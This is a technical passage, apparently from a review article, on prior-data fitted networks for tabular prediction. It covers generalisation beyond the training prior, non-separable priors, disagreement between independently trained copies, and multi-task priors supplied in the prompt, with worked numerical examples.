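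Some generalization beyond the prior is plausible. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small networks only on decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, and then gave them sine waves. A linear decoder recovered the frequency of new waves from the networks' activations with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.09 for untrained networks. The activations therefore contained useful information about functions the prior never generated, but this does not show that the networks could predict the curves well.

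*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) treats the trained network as an ordinary statistical predictor to analyze whether predictions on a task missing from pretraining keep improving as the table grows. The network's variance vanishes if the influence of each single row does, but its bias vanishes only if the predictions come to depend on rows close to the query. The transformer architecture of the time guaranteed only the first condition. For example, a predictor that always returns the overall share of positive labels becomes very stable in a large table but never learns how the label depends on the columns. More rows can therefore improve predictions by reducing variance alone, while the error caused by the missing task remains.

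### Fitting the features at the expense of the labels

Kobialka and colleagues identify another way a mismatched prior can harm predictions. They call a prior separable if the features (the input columns) are distributed independently of the rule that generates labels from them. Mixing generators generally breaks this independence. For example, if a table's features look like the output of a tree-based generator, a tree-like label rule becomes more probable before the network has seen any labels.

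This is useful evidence if features and labels are related in real tables as they are in the prior, but it can mislead if they aren't. For each task in the prior, the KL divergence from the true distribution is the sum of a term for the features and a term for the labels given the features. As the number of rows grows, the posterior favours the task with the smallest sum, which may not be the one that predicts labels best.

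Suppose that a table has one binary feature and one binary label, each equal to 1 with probability 0.8 and independent of the other. The prior includes only two tasks:

| Task | Probability that the feature is 1 | Probability that the label is 1 | Feature divergence (nats) | Label divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |

Task A predicts the labels perfectly, but each row favours task B by 0.64 nats on average. After 20 rows the odds are typically about 350,000 to one for B, and the posterior predictive gives every label a probability of 0.5. Adding more rows makes this worse. If the prior had paired both label rules with the same mixture of feature distributions, the features would have provided no evidence about the label rule, and the predictive probability would have settled on 0.8.

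Kobialka and colleagues prove that an exact posterior that converges under a separable prior always reaches the best label fit available in the prior. Under a non-separable prior, it can fall short of that fit by an arbitrarily large amount. Wide tables seem especially prone to this problem, because every column adds evidence about the features while each row has only one label. Ten independent columns like the one above would together add 8.3 nats of evidence against task A per row.

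The theorem is about the exact posterior, but trained networks also appear to use features as evidence in this way. Kobialka and colleagues trained TabICL on a small non-separable prior for which they could compute the exact predictions. With two labelled rows, the network followed the Bayesian predictor that also updates on the query's features, not the one that updates only on the labelled rows. This confirms the mechanism for tasks drawn from the prior, but we can't infer from it how much label accuracy TabPFN or TabICL lose on real tables.

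### Disagreement between copies

Hülskamp and colleagues looked for a sign of error that they could measure without the exact posterior or the true labels. They trained several networks with the same architecture and prior but different random seeds and training tables, then compared their predictions on TabArena.

More training data removed only part of the disagreement. The estimation error, which comes from training on a finite number of tables, fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. Disagreement fell quickly at first but levelled off after about 10,000 tables. Between that point and the largest training set, the share of predictions on which two small TabICLv2 copies chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Larger networks reduced this share a little, from 7.5% to 5.9% as the number of parameters rose from 1.5 million to 9 million.

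Averaging the copies' predictions gives a lower expected log loss than the copies have on average, unless they all agree. This follows from the identity that Chlon and colleagues used for different orders of a prompt. On real classification tables, with 1,000 rows, ensembles of four or eight small networks improved the log predictive density by 1.7–3.1% over their average member. With 10,000 rows, far more than in training, the improvement was 1.8–2.8%.

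The researchers also trained eight full-size TabICLv2 classifiers, each for 27.5% of the official number of steps. An ensemble of all eight reached an Elo rating of 1552 on TabArena, within the margin of error of the official model's 1575. The researchers point out that training the eight in parallel takes about 37% as long as training the official model. But together they used about 2.2 times as many steps, and the ensemble has to run eight networks for every prediction.

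The copies should disagree more on real tables that are further from the prior. Training pushes them all towards the same predictions on common tables but doesn't constrain them on tables the prior never generates, where their predictions depend more on the random seed and the tables they trained on. Hülskamp and colleagues report more disagreement on BeyondArena's grouped, clustered and temporal datasets, which they regard as outside the prior.

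But the copies share a prior and an architecture, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose two copies trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins see a long run from a 0.6 coin and give heads probabilities of 0.78 and 0.82. Their average excess loss is 0.107 nats, and averaging their predictions lowers it only to 0.105, because both copies have converged to the 0.8 coin. In the Kobialka example, copies that all converged to task B would agree perfectly. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the table resembles the prior, though high disagreement is still a reason to distrust a prediction.

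No one has measured the off-support error on real data, the part of the earlier decomposition that covers tasks the prior can't produce. Calculating it requires the true label probabilities of the real task and the closest task in the prior. A real table contains labels but not their probabilities, and finding the closest task is hard when the prior's likelihoods can't be computed. Hülskamp and colleagues note that recent attempts to judge priors by the distance between synthetic and real tables have had limited success.

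### Supplying the prior in the prompt

One remedy is to let the user change the prior without retraining. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) does this by putting several example datasets before the one to be predicted. These datasets come from different tasks that share a prior, so they indicate which tasks are likely.

For each training sequence, the experimenters draw the settings λ of a prior, such as its mean, and then draw 21 tasks from that prior. The first 20 tasks supply the prefix, with 50 examples each, and the last is the target. Special tokens separate the datasets, and only predictions on the target count towards the loss. By the log-loss argument, the optimal prediction for a query x, given the target's examples C and the prefix D, is

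p(y | x, C, D) = ∫∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | C, λ) p(λ | C, D) dw dλ

where w is the target task. The prefix affects the prediction only through λ, and so does not count as extra examples of w.

In the main regression experiment, the eight coefficients of w have variance 1 around a shared mean μ, which is drawn uniformly from −8 to 8. The prefix determines 160 such coefficients quite precisely, which narrows μ to within about 0.08. Without the prefix, a network has to start from the whole range. Zhu and colleagues compared their small GPT-2 model with an MCMC sampler that was given the form of the prior and inferred μ from the same data. The two made nearly the same predictions when μ was inside the training range. When μ was outside it and the target had few examples, the network did better, apparently because it extrapolated while the sampler was restricted to values of μ within the range.

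A second experiment varied how heavy the tails of the prior were, using Student's t-distributions with ν degrees of freedom (a smaller ν means heavier tails). A network trained only at log ν = 3 still predicted well at log ν = 1, but its predictions deteriorated from log ν = 0 downward, where the distribution no longer has a mean. Only networks trained on priors with log ν of −2 or below did well across the whole range down to −3. The sampler succeeded and failed in almost the same cases. All these priors give positive density to every coefficient vector, so the experiment tests unfamiliar priors over linear tasks, not tasks outside the training prior's support.

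Results on real temperature data were mixed. The network predicted air temperature from location, elevation and time, and its prefix contained two datasets from the same region but different periods. When training covered all of 2019, the prefix improved the average negative log-likelihood on 2020 data from −2.00 to −2.31 (lower is better). When training covered only the first half of 2019 and the test covered the second half, the prefix worsened it from −0.39 to 7.13. The prefix had improved results on validation data from the end of the training period, so a user would have had no warning. A variant designed to ignore the order of the prefix datasets was harmed less, but it also did better without a prefix (−0.58) than with one (−0.20).
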